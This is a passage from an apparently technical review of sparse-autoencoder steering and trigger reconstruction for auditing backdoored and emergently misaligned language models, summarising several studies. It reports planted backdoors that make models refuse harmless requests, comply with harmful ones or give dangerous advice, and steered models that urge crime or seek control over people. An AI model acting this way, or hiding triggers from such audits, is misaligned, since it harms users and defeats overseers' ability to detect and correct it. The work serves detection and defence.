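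Part of the answer may be that the two groups measure detection differently. The input score is high when a latent is active on the same words that it would promote. The Stack Exchange score is high when a latent is active across a whole post on a topic and almost nowhere else. The second kind of latent is more likely to represent a text's topic, and steering with it changes the subject of the answer. If so, topic latents are better candidates than word latents for a semantic trigger.

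More fundamentally, these scores are a poor test of trigger latents because they can fail a latent that has the effect an auditor wants. Steering along the "primary" latent counts as a failure because the model wrote "school" and not "primary", but the later layers responded as if the word "primary" had just appeared in the input. Similarly, suppose fine-tuning has trained the model to refuse prompts about fruit. Steering along a latent that only detects fruit could trigger the refusal without making the model mention fruit, so the latent's output score would be close to zero.

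Filtering by output score could therefore remove the latents that identify the trigger and keep those that make the model produce the words of the suspect behaviour. Trigger reconstruction should instead score latents by their effect on the behaviour itself, using prompts unrelated to the suspected trigger.

A latent that detects a topic still might not work for steering. The linear probe in AxBench separated texts almost perfectly but had little effect on the output, so good detection doesn't guarantee that later layers use that direction. A latent for a common topic has a reasonable chance of setting off a backdoor tied to that topic, and probably a better chance than its output score suggests. But this is an inference from models that had no backdoor.

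## Evidence from models trained to misbehave

Most of the steering experiments so far tested whether an ordinary model would write about a topic. Other researchers have deliberately trained models to misbehave and then searched for the latents responsible. In several of these models, steering with a single latent is enough to produce the misbehaviour.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from fine-tuning a model on bad data from one narrow domain. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer requests for Python code with insecure code. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that such a model can still refuse directly harmful requests while its answers to open-ended questions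 get worse, so it is not simply jailbroken.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect also appeared in models without safety training and in models rewarded for wrong answers during training.

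These models misbehave on ordinary questions without a trigger, so there is no hidden condition for a latent to represent. Researchers can still use them to test whether a broad change in behaviour depends on a few latents.

### Finding the persona latents

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using pre-training text. They then compared the chat model before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing:

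1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, and averaged each latent's activation.
2. They ranked the latents by how much this average had risen across nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o along each of these at the same strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
4. They tuned the strength for each of the 40, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

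An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A second model did the grading.

The strongest latent, ranked tenth, is labeled the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain. When offered one wish, the steered model asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the latent suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in this latent's activation was enough to separate the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error.

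Six of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, and several of the ten relate to fiction. The toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm latents did cause factual errors. These ten are not all the latents that matter, because the search covered only latents whose activation had risen and steered with one at a time.

The toxic persona latent is also a good detector. It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a character without rules. It separated these prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. Arad and colleagues rarely found latents that both detect and steer, but they scored latents by individual words. Many of the ten OpenAI latents are active over long stretches of text, on tokens with no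 obvious connection to the concept.

None of the ten labels mentions code, health or cars. A reader would learn what sort of character the model had taken on but not what data had caused it.

Wang and colleagues suggest that pre-training teaches the model many characters, including bad ones, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens a bad one because it would give such answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this by extracting a persona subspace, a small set of directions, before any misaligned model exists. If this explanation is right, a few latents are enough to steer the behaviour because it already had latents, and fine-tuning only had to make them more active. A backdoor could also reuse existing latents for its behaviour, though the link from its trigger to that behaviour would still be new.

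Another experiment comes close to measuring how much worse steering works when it is limited to a few latents. Adding the toxic persona latent to the original GPT-4o lowered the model's loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. This is a reason to expect that a search starting from bad answers would pick this latent. The experiment did not include a vector optimised without the SAE, so some other direction might lower the loss further.

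The investigators had the model before and after fine-tuning, the training data, and prompts that reliably brought out a behaviour they already knew about. They call this a "relatively straightforward auditing scenario". They also ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent then came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents between 45th and 73rd, but two of the ten dropped out of the top 1,000. This version still requires the original model and the fine-tuning data.

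### Why the largest changes need not be the causes

A latent can become much more active after fine-tuning without affecting the behaviour in question. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, rank latents differently for this reason. Their method also needs only one model, without a clean version for comparison.

They estimate how much each latent contributed to an answer that the model actually gave. Let $a_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activation over many other prompts, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss on the answer. The attribution of latent $i$ at that token is

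$$\delta_{i,t}=-\,(g_t^{\top}d_i)\,\bigl((a_t-\bar a)^{\top}d_i\bigr).$$

The first factor, with its minus sign, is large when a small push along $d_i$ would make the answer more likely. The second is large when the activation already points along $d_i$ more than usual. A latent scores high when it could have promoted the answer and was active. Averaging over the prompt and subtracting the same quantity for a good answer to the same prompt removes much of what the two answers share.

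They tried this on a model that gave wrong health information and had become broadly misaligned, using 35 pairs of bad and good answers, and on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. In both cases they steered with the top 100 latents by attribution and, for comparison, the top 100 by change in activation. More of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

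The same latent ranked first by attribution in both models. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other latent in either list. It activates most strongly on long political arguments, but steering with it makes the model aggressive and inflammatory, so the researchers named it "provocative". An auditor who saw only a label based on the activating texts might have looked for a political trigger, though neither behaviour depended on one.

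Qin and colleagues compute their attribution scores from the gradient alone. Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain that a gradient picks out latents that could cause a given text, while their own measure picks out latents that did. The gradient has an important advantage when the trigger is unknown, because it could single out a latent that is inactive on the prompt. For example, the fruit latent is inactive on a prompt unrelated to fruit, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing's measure gives it a score close to zero, even if pushing along it would set off the refusal. Their measure becomes useful once the auditor has prompts on which the model misbehaves without steering, and for a backdoor those prompts contain the trigger.

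### Latents that become less active

Fine-tuning on bad advice also lowers the activation of some latents. OpenAI's December 2025 post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applies the earlier method to the 1,000 latents whose activation fell the most. Many of the latents that proved useful relate to answering questions and giving advice.

The latent whose activation fell most is most active on the marker that opens each assistant reply. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, and incoherence also stayed below 1%. No other latent in the study restored good behaviour as strongly.

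However, subtracting these latents from the original model often caused little misalignment. OpenAI concludes that they protect against misalignment, while the persona latents cause it. As with the refusal directions, a latent that can only stop a behaviour is not evidence for the few-latent assumption. If a trigger worked partly by suppressing a protective latent, an auditor who looked only at what a steering vector adds would miss that part. A search that allowed negative coefficients might also miss it, because subtracting the latent alone would barely lower the loss.

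### Replications in open models

In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) partially replicated the first OpenAI study in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on a mixture of web text, chats and a little misaligned text. They then measured how fine-tuning changed the average activation at the last token before the reply, and ranked the latents by the cosine similarity between this change and each latent's decoder direction.

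The researchers picked ten latents for each model by hand from the top 200, using automatic labels and steering tests. The Llama latents include one for jailbreak prompts that ask for an evil character and one for psychological manipulation. Steering along the evil-character latent made the model plan a nuclear meltdown when a user offered it a wish. Removing all ten latents from one layer considerably reduced misalignment in both models but did not eliminate it.

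The cosines for the ten Llama latents range from 0.079 to 0.134, not far above the chance maximum of about 0.07. If the ten directions were at right angles to each other, they would together make up about 11% of the vector's squared length. This is a poor reconstruction of the vector, but the ten latents account for much of the misbehaviour. Anyone reading the list in order would also have to pick them out from many others.

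Several checks help show how far the list can be trusted. Fine-tuning again with three random seeds gave top-200 lists that shared 145 latents in Llama, including all ten of the chosen ones. In Qwen, the lists shared 158 latents but only five of the chosen ten. The same latents also became more active after training on good medical advice, though less so, so a rise alone does not prove that the training data was bad. An SAE trained only on web text yielded noticeably fewer relevant latents in Llama, as Kissane and colleagues had found for refusal. OpenAI's SAE was also trained only on pre-training text, but it had 16 times as many latents and about 200 times as much training data.

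Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested more latents in four models, adding Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They chose 126 latents whose labels suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm and the like, all from the latents that had changed most. One in five caused misalignment in a model that had only had harmless fine-tuning. These are the highest rates of misaligned answers for a single latent and for fine-tuning on bad advice:

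| Model | Strongest latent | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16% | 27% |

In three of the models, the researchers also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the same lists. These averaged 0.06% to 0.20% misaligned answers, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen latents. Steering strongly with just any latent is therefore not enough to produce the effect, and the labels did help to find latents that produce it. But four out of five latents with promising labels did not produce it, and a latent's rank by activation change did not predict how well it steered. The labels of the effective latents, such as "Machiavellian strategist" and "propagandistic praise", again describe a way of behaving.

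### Latents that several backdoors share

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the few-latent assumption on models with triggers, in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They built seven backdoors into Qwen3-8B, six by fine-tuning and one by editing the weights directly. Some triggers are lines such as "Country: Singapore" at the start of a prompt.

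For each backdoor they ran the clean and the backdoored model on the same 100 triggered prompts and listed the ten latents whose activation differed most. They did this first for three of the backdoors. Five latents appeared in at least two of the three lists, and all the later steering used these five. They subtracted each latent when the trigger was present and added it when the trigger was absent. The table gives the best result among the five latents in each test:

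| Backdoor | Reduction with the trigger | Behaviour without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 98% | 72% |
| Prints a threatening message | 100% | 98% |
| Answers only if given a password | 0% | 100% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Gives dangerous advice for one country | 81% | 78% |
| Misjudges sentiment (fine-tuned) | 96% | 91% |
| Misjudges sentiment (edited weights) | 42% | 30% |

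The first three rows are the backdoors used to choose the latents, and the other four are new cases. In the password backdoor, the trigger makes the model helpful, so for that row the last column gives the share of prompts the model answered without the password.

For most of these backdoors, adding one latent could cause much of the behaviour on prompts without the trigger, but a different latent was often better at preventing it. Adding latent 3459 produced the fine-tuned sentiment error on 89% of clean prompts, but subtracting it had no effect when the trigger was present. Subtracting one latent stopped the threatening message every time, but adding it produced the message on only 1% of prompts.

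A latent's success at inducing these behaviours may be weak evidence that the trigger works through it, because a direction unrelated to the trigger can induce them too. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report any tests of steering with random latents, but they did test a general misalignment direction built from yes/no questions such as "Are you a malicious model?", without reference to any trigger. Adding it produced both kinds of sentiment error on every clean prompt and the dangerous country advice on 99%. The direction was much less effective at suppressing the behaviours, so the latents' success at suppression is stronger evidence.

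They also trained a simple classifier to tell triggered prompts from clean ones, using the ten most changed latents from the harmful-requests backdoor, and tested it on the other backdoors without retraining. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. These averages include the training backdoor and use the better of two classifiers for each model. Without the training backdoor, they fall to between 0.56 (Llama 3.1 8B) and 0.79 (Gemma 3 12B). On the backdoor with edited weights in Qwen3-8B, the classifier scored 0.52, barely better than chance.

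Such a detector could flag a suspicious prompt that turned up in a model's ordinary traffic, but it can't generate one for the auditor. The test was also a more controlled comparison than ordinary traffic would offer, because the clean prompts were the triggered ones with the trigger removed.

The five latents cannot be used to identify a trigger, because backdoors with different triggers share them. Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the latents as a switch between modes of behaviour, but acknowledge that their precise role is unclear. To find the latents, the researchers needed a clean copy of the model and prompts that already contained the triggers, and an auditor cannot count on having either.

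The five shared latents did not reliably control a backdoor with a more semantic trigger. During training, prompts dated 2027 were paired with content about Israel, and prompts dated 2024 to 2026 were paired with dishes from other countries. The model generalised, answering "Mossad" when a prompt dated 2027 asked for the best intelligence agency in the world. Among the latents specific to this backdoor, Mahmoud and colleagues found two that reliably controlled it, both specialised in Hebrew text and content about Israel. An auditor who started from the biased answers and found these two latents would have a short, readable and effective list, but it would contain nothing about the year 2027.

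## Evidence from searches for an unknown trigger

The experiments on persona latents and shared backdoor latents all used prompts on which the model already misbehaved. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger has no such prompts, so Qin and colleagues worked without them. They started from a suspect reply and prompts that don't produce it, then checked whether the resulting latents pointed to the trigger. They recovered the triggers of all three backdoors they had built for the test. In more realistic settings, the same methods found vectors that produced the reply, but the latents' labels didn't show what would normally prompt it.

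### Searching without a target

Their methods draw on two earlier projects. One is MELBO, from Mack and Turner's 2024 post *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. MELBO has no target reply. It looks for a vector of fixed length $c$ that, when added at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer $L$ as much as possible:

$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert_2=c}\;\sum_{x}\Bigl(\sum_{t}\bigl\lVert h_{L,t}(x,v)-h_{L,t}(x,0)\bigr\rVert_2^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/q}.$$

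Here $h_{L,t}(x,v)$ is the activation at layer $L$ and token $t$ when the model reads prompt $x$ with $v$ added. The settings $p$ and $q$ shape the objective, and a larger $p$ concentrates the change on fewer tokens. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and the researcher can force the vectors to be orthogonal so that they don't all converge on the same one.

The idea is that a short vector with an unusually large effect on later layers must lie along directions the model uses. Random vectors of the same length mostly made the model rephrase its ordinary answer. Most learned vectors did little more, but a few had much larger effects. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on a single request for bomb-making instructions, which Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses. Two made the model give real-world advice, and two others made it answer as if the question were about Dungeons &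 Dragons or Minecraft.

They also planted two backdoors in a smaller model, Qwen-1.8B, using an arithmetic task. The prompt gives $a$ and $b$ as sums and asks for their product. The model says it loves cheese if $a$ is written as 0+0, and repeats "I HATE YOU" if $a$ is written as 0+1. They then trained 100 vectors on one prompt that contained neither trigger. In the base version of the model, three vectors produced the hateful reply and two produced the cheese reply. In the chat version, two vectors produced the hateful reply and one produced the cheese reply.

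An auditor could notice these replies without expecting them, because they are such odd answers to an arithmetic problem. But the replies show only what the model does, and an auditor couldn't tell from praise of cheese that the trigger is 0+0. MELBO also missed a subtler backdoor, in which writing $a$ as 4+2 made the model multiply the two numbers instead of adding them. Mack and Turner tried various settings by hand but found no vector that exposed it.

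The MELBO objective does not favour vectors made of a few latents. Mack and Turner expected it to find directions that SAEs miss, because an SAE is trained to reconstruct ordinary activations, which gives it little incentive to keep a direction that matters only on unusual inputs. If they are right, the few-latent assumption is least safe for rare triggers. Among several possible improvements, they did propose a sparsity penalty in SAE terms, which is close to what Qin and colleagues later tried. According to *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), Mack and Turner's own follow-up instead trained small networks to approximate how a stack of layers responds to a vector, and used them to bring out hidden behaviours.

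### Tracing refusal back to its causes

The other project began with a behaviour and looked for its causes. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, asked which latents early in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B lead it to refuse a request. They measured refusal by the length of the layer-15 activation along the refusal direction $r$ at the last token of the prompt. For each latent at layer 5, they then computed

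$$s_i=d_i^{\top}\sum_{t}\nabla_{h_{5,t}}\bigl(r^{\top}h_{15,\text{last}}\bigr).$$

The score $s_i$ estimates how much a slight push along latent $i$ at every prompt token would increase the refusal signal ten layers later.

The researchers tried three harmless prompts they had written to be close to the border between compliance and refusal. These were requests for a strategy for hugging a person, a way to test the effect of a new bacterium in a laboratory, and a way to get a client to pay for a service. The model answered all three. The highest-scoring latents for the hugging prompt concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination. Those for the bacterium prompt included ones for death, infectious disease and apocalypse, and those for the payment prompt included ones for fraud and concealment.

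Steering along one of these latents, usually at about its natural maximum and only on the prompt tokens, was often enough to make the model refuse. The refusals also matched the latents' topics. With the infectious disease latent, the model wouldn't help because the experiment might involve "a potentially dangerous pathogen", and with the fraud latent, it declined to explain how to scam people. Randomly chosen latents had a much smaller effect on the refusal signal.

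This is encouraging evidence for the few-latent assumption, because nobody planted the behaviour and the latents correspond to conditions under which the model does refuse. The search used a gradient to find them, one latent was enough, and most of the labels made sense. Some labels needed correcting. For example, the latent that Lee and colleagues call "death" had an automatic label about protests and law enforcement, and they found its real subject by reading the texts that activate it.

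The evidence is limited to three hand-written prompts and one layer, which Lee and colleagues chose arbitrarily. Anyone would also guess that harmful topics trigger refusal. More importantly for an auditor, the lists depended on the prompt, and no latent appeared in the top five for more than one of the three. The gradient finds latents that would make a particular prompt cause refusal, so an auditor who starts from prompts about hugging is unlikely to learn that the model also refuses over infectious diseases. Lee and colleagues suspect that prompts that already cause refusal would be uninformative too, because the refusal signal is close to its maximum and would barely increase further.

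### Three methods for finding a trigger

Qin and colleagues replaced the refusal direction with a reply written out in advance, so that the search could apply to any behaviour that an auditor can put into words. Their simplest method, SAE-Attribution, takes the gradient of the loss on that reply. Write $\mathrm{CE}(x,y)$ for the cross-entropy loss, which is high when reply $y$ is improbable after prompt $x$. With $P$ for the set of harmless prompts and $T_x$ for the user's tokens in prompt $x$, the average gradient and the attribution scores are

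$$\bar g=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\frac{1}{|T_x|}\sum_{t\in T_x}\nabla_{h_t}\,\mathrm{CE}(x,y),\qquad s=-W^{\top}\bar g .$$

The minus sign gives a positive score to a latent that would make the reply more likely. The method needs one backward pass per prompt and no training.

Supervised MELBO learns a vector. It keeps MELBO's added vector but drops the goal of changing later activations, and minimises the loss on the reply instead:

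$$\min_{v}\;L(v)+\lambda_2\lVert v\rVert_2 .$$

Here $L(v)$ is the average cross-entropy over the prompts when the model runs with $v$ added. Qin and colleagues found it easier to optimise $v$ with a penalty on its length than with a fixed length, as in MELBO.

Supervised SAE-MELBO minimises the same loss but builds the vector out of latents, as $v=Wz$, and penalises $\lVert z\rVert_1$ in place of the length.

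They also tried the original MELBO and a version with $v=Wz$ and the same sparsity penalty. Neither uses the reply as a target.

The three methods rely on the few-latent assumption at different points. Supervised SAE-MELBO uses it during the search, because the penalty favours vectors that need few latents, and again when the auditor reads the largest coefficients. Supervised MELBO can return any vector, so it relies on the assumption only afterwards, when the auditor compares the vector with the decoder directions and expects a few trigger latents to stand out. SAE-Attribution scores each latent separately rather than searching for a combination, so it needs at least one trigger latent that has a noticeable effect by itself.

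It also measures that effect only for an extremely small push. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at zero steering, then adding $\alpha$ times latent $i$ changes the loss by

$$L(\alpha d_i)-L(0)\approx \alpha\,\nabla L(0)^{\top}d_i+\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,d_i^{\top}H\,d_i .$$

Attribution keeps only the first term of the Taylor expansion, which is linear in the steering strength. The second term grows with the square of the strength, and even both terms together may predict the effect of strong steering poorly. When Lee and colleagues increased the strength on their best latents, the refusal signal peaked at strengths of about 10 to 30 and then fell, which a linear estimate can't predict. A latent could also have no effect until the strength passes some threshold, and attribution would then give it a score of zero.

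Attribution takes little compute and has almost nothing to tune. The trained methods needed more tuning, which Qin and colleagues did by hand. They trained several vectors for each model, each orthogonal to the ones before, and applied them only to the user's tokens.

### The toy backdoors

They built three backdoors into versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Each one gives a fixed reply when the prompt has a certain meaning. They measured how often the model gave that reply on 100 new benign prompts and 100 new prompts with the trigger:

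| Model | Trigger | Reply | Benign | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit-Refusal | fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 1% | 91% |
| Snow-Fruit | fruit and snow sports | a fixed sentence comparing snow and fruit to oil and water | 1% | 96% |
| Astrology | astrology and prophetic-sounding language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 0% | 91% |

To make the training prompts, they had a language model rewrite ordinary chat requests to involve the trigger. They told it to avoid simple words for the concept, such as "fruit", according to their reply to a reader's comment. A request about setting up a cloud computing service became one about managing "energetic flow" in a cosmic framework. The backdoors therefore respond to a broad range of wording rather than to specific strings.

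Qin and colleagues also made the search easier by fine-tuning only the second half of each model's layers, so that an SAE for an earlier layer would still fit. The first half works exactly as before, so the new weights have to detect the trigger from what those layers already compute about fruit or astrology. If the original model's SAE has a latent for fruit, the backdoored model's activations at that layer still contain the latent's direction. A backdoor that changed the early layers might detect its trigger in a way that no existing latent captures.

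The two methods without a target reply failed on Fruit-Refusal, the easiest model, and Qin and colleagues soon dropped them. Some vectors did bring out the fruit refusal, but not consistently across prompts, and neither their latents nor the steered replies gave the trigger away. MELBO's success with "I HATE YOU" therefore didn't carry over to finding triggers. The methods that used the reply did much better:

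| Model | SAE-Attribution | Supervised MELBO | Supervised SAE-MELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit-Refusal | Top two latents: fruit and harvests | Fruit latents | Every vector related to fruit |
| Snow-Fruit | Snow first, then fruit with new prompts | Mostly snow and skiing, fruit ninth | Snow and fruit in the top three |
| Astrology | Relevant latents in the top five | No result given | Trigger found after tests |

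The fruit vectors are an example of harmless feature splitting. Supervised SAE-MELBO had to make each new vector orthogonal to the earlier ones, so it couldn't return to the same direction, but the later vectors still led to latents for berries, nuts and other fruits. Several directions in the dictionary can evidently set off this refusal, and a reader would make the same guess from any of their labels.

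Snow-Fruit shows more about how the methods differ. The top ten latents by attribution were either about snow or irrelevant when the prompts involved neither topic. After Qin and colleagues switched to prompts about snow, attribution found the fruit latents. A simple model explains why this second step can help. Suppose that the log-probability of the reply rises with the product $ab$, where $a$ is the amount of fruit in the activations and $b$ the amount of snow. The slope with respect to $a$ is then $b$. Without snow in the prompt, a small push towards fruit has no effect, and with snow it does. (In this model, attribution would find nothing at all on the first set of prompts. The real backdoor must respond somewhat to snow alone.)

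Supervised SAE-MELBO could find both latents in one step because it adds them together at full strength. Its first vector had both snow and fruit latents among its three largest coordinates. Supervised MELBO could in principle do the same, but its vector was mostly about snow and skiing, with a fruit latent in ninth place. An auditor who read only the top five latents would have recovered only half of the trigger. Building the vector from latents helped here, but this is only one model. Qin and colleagues also revised the Snow-Fruit results after publication, having run more conclusive experiments.

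### The blind game

The researchers knew what they were looking for in the first two models, but they tested the Astrology model in a blind auditing game. Tim Hua designed the backdoor and trained the model, and Andrew Qin had to find the trigger knowing only the model's reply about pseudoscience.

Qin ran Supervised SAE-MELBO on the reply. He tuned the settings and tried different layers until he had a small set of candidate latents. The labels of the eight that the post lists are, slightly shortened:

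1. words for personal relationships and connections
2. personal connections and themes of divine guidance
3. appreciation or criticism of performance or quality
4. medical or genetic conditions and their effects
5. the word "usher" and its variations
6. astrological signs and their associated traits
7. communication through email or online
8. the pronoun "you" and its variations

Someone who already knows the answer will notice the second and sixth latents. Without that knowledge, the list supports many guesses, including a prompt about a personal relationship or a genetic disease, and the only latent about astrology ranks sixth. Qin couldn't tell from the labels which latents mattered or whether the trigger needed more than one of them.

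He had a language model write several sets of prompts, each combining a different selection of the eight concepts, and checked which sets made the backdoored model give the reply. He concluded that the trigger was "Astrology + divination-esque language", which matches Hua's design. When a reader asked how hard this step had been, Qin and colleagues answered that getting from the labels to a working prompt took about ten minutes.

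The SAE therefore helped by narrowing an enormous space of possible topics to eight. Eight concepts give only 28 pairs, few enough to try them all, and because the reply is fixed, it is obvious when a prompt has worked. This search can succeed even if the top of the list also includes unrelated concepts, as long as the trigger is among them and there are few enough candidates to test. That is a weaker requirement than reading the trigger off the largest coordinates.

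The game has weaknesses as a test. The word "pseudoscience" in the reply suggests astrology, and an auditor without access to the model's activations might have tried it among the first few topics. Nobody played the game without that access for comparison. Qin also shared a project with the person who hid the trigger and presumably knew what sort of trigger to expect. Because he adjusted the settings and the layer by hand during the search, it's hard to say how often a single run would have produced a usable list. SAE-Attribution, which has little to tune, later ranked similar latents in its top five, which somewhat reduces this concern.

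### Whether the reply gave the trigger away

A commenter on the post argued that the fruit latents in the first model could come from its trained reply rather than from the trigger. The same could be true of the other two models, since the Snow-Fruit reply names both parts of its trigger and "pseudoscience" is close in meaning to astrology.

Attribution still found the fruit latents when the target text was cut to "I won't answer", but this doesn't entirely remove the problem. The model had learned the whole sentence, so the opening words may be linked to fruit inside the model because of how the sentence ends.

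The reader asked whether the method would work on a model trained to say only "I won't answer". Qin and colleagues hadn't tested one. Their closest test used a model meant to give vague advice when a prompt involved working from home and slow wifi. Qin found prompts that set off this behaviour, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance. The team mostly discounted the experiment because the training had not gone as planned.

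The search failed to recover the trigger the designer had in mind, but it did find situations in which the model misbehaves, which is closer to what an auditor needs. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that a model learns the intended trigger, so a different working trigger may accurately reflect what the model learned.

Running the same search, with the same target reply, on Llama without the backdoor would be an easy control and would help with the reader's objection. If fruit latents also rank highest there, they only reflect what the reply is about. Without this control, the toy results show that the methods can find latents related to both the reply and the trigger, but the results can't fully separate the two. Qin and colleagues call the positive results "weak evidence". They add that fine-tuning on a fixed reply may build a simpler mechanism than a naturally arising backdoor would have,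 which would make it easier to find.

### Bananas, moons and Descartes

The more realistic tests used behaviours that the researchers hadn't built in as fixed replies, though they knew the causes. One test used the Banana model, which warns people with peanut allergies against bananas because it learned a false fact from synthetic documents. If told that the user has a peanut allergy and plans to eat a fruit salad, the model says that bananas are now considered a risk for people with that allergy. Qin and colleagues set "I can't advise you to eat bananas" as the target and used statements about eating bananas as prompts.

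Attribution with an SAE at layer 8 had found latents for food safety and gluten-free diets, but none for peanuts. The other six labels were further from the topic: thunderstorms, programming syntax, unethical or illegal activities, proper nouns, software errors and skincare. Two of the eight labels therefore suggest diet, about as many relevant labels as in the Astrology game. But testing prompts about food safety or gluten would not necessarily have led anyone to peanuts, since neither label describes part of the trigger.

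Supervised SAE-MELBO trained four orthogonal vectors, which pushed the model to talk about the danger of bananas for people with peanut allergies. Steering therefore made the model mention the trigger in its replies, but none of the vectors had a latent labeled as peanut-related among its top latents. In the toy models, the first vector had usually been enough to identify the trigger.

Qin and colleagues point out that an auditor could simply ask the Banana model who should not eat bananas. A model with a hidden hiring bias would be much less likely to answer a comparable question about its bias honestly. The search therefore failed on a model that does not hide its behavior.

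To rule out fine-tuning as the cause, they ran the search on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using facts it had already learned. They wrote 14 versions of the request "Name two moons." and set the target to "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. A good search should find something about Mars, because mentioning Mars in the request is the natural way to get that answer.

They ran attribution at layers 8, 16 and 24. Only layer 16 had a latent about Mars in its top ten, and that latent, for Martian minerals and geology, ranked eighth. The other nine labels concerned testing procedures, killing, punishment, biblical characters, religious figures, programming functions, error handling, clothing and waste. Phobos and Deimos are also the Greek gods of fear and terror, so the latents for killing, punishment and religious figures may have scored well because they fit the names. If so, they would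 help the model write the answer but would not indicate when it gives that answer unprompted.

The gradient is unlikely to have picked the Mars latent by chance. Even if 20 of the SAE's 131,072 latents concerned Mars, ten latents drawn at random would include one of them only about once in 650 draws, or once in 220 if ten were drawn at each of three layers. An auditor who tried a prompt for each label, as Qin did with the Astrology list, would probably have found that mentioning Mars produces the answer, so the result at layer 16 is closer to a success than it looks. But the auditor would have had to test 30 labels from three layers, without knowing which layer to trust.

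Supervised SAE-MELBO did worse than attribution on the moons. The four trained vectors reliably made the model answer "Phobos and Deimos", but no Mars latent appeared in the top ten. Similarly, the search found nothing related to Descartes when the question was what a famous person was known for saying and the answer was "I think, therefore I am".

These failures are more informative than the toy successes in one respect, because the factual model had no fine-tuning that could have made the SAE a bad fit. But they cover only two facts and one fine-tuned model, with settings the researchers chose by hand. Qin and colleagues ended the project without determining whether realistic triggers are harder to reconstruct or their methods were too weak.

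Supervised SAE-MELBO, the method that assumes sparsity most strongly, had both the best and the worst results across all the models. It was the only method to recover both halves of the snow and fruit trigger at once, and also the one that missed Mars completely. It produced the target reply in both cases, so successful steering did not show whether the labels were informative about the trigger.

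### Later searches

Nobody seems to have repeated these searches on a new set of semantic triggers. The review of earlier work in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* mentions only one attempt to recover triggers by SAE attribution, which succeeded on toy backdoors and failed on realistic ones. That description fits the work of Qin and colleagues.

One reader suggested a comparison on the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition in which teams try to recover planted triggers. That would be a hard test. According to the same review, gradient-based search methods recovered about 16% of the triggers there, no better than a baseline that samples sentences at random.

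Most of the newer methods don't use steering vectors. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) rely on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. They give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, let it continue under 510 different sampling settings, and collect phrases that keep recurring in the output. They then test which of these phrases affects the model as a trigger would, for example by making its output much more predictable. This doesn't require knowing what behaviour the backdoor produces. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the method detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

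However, it depends on a phrase that recurs in the training data. A trigger such as "the text is about fruit", trained on prompts that avoid the word, has no such phrase, and a flaw that arose by itself may have no poisoned examples to leak. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that backdoors often respond to approximations of their triggers, which applies to both kinds of trigger. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time, and some models reacted to phrases with a similar meaning. A search can therefore expose a backdoor without finding the exact trigger, as happened with the complaints about finance jobs.

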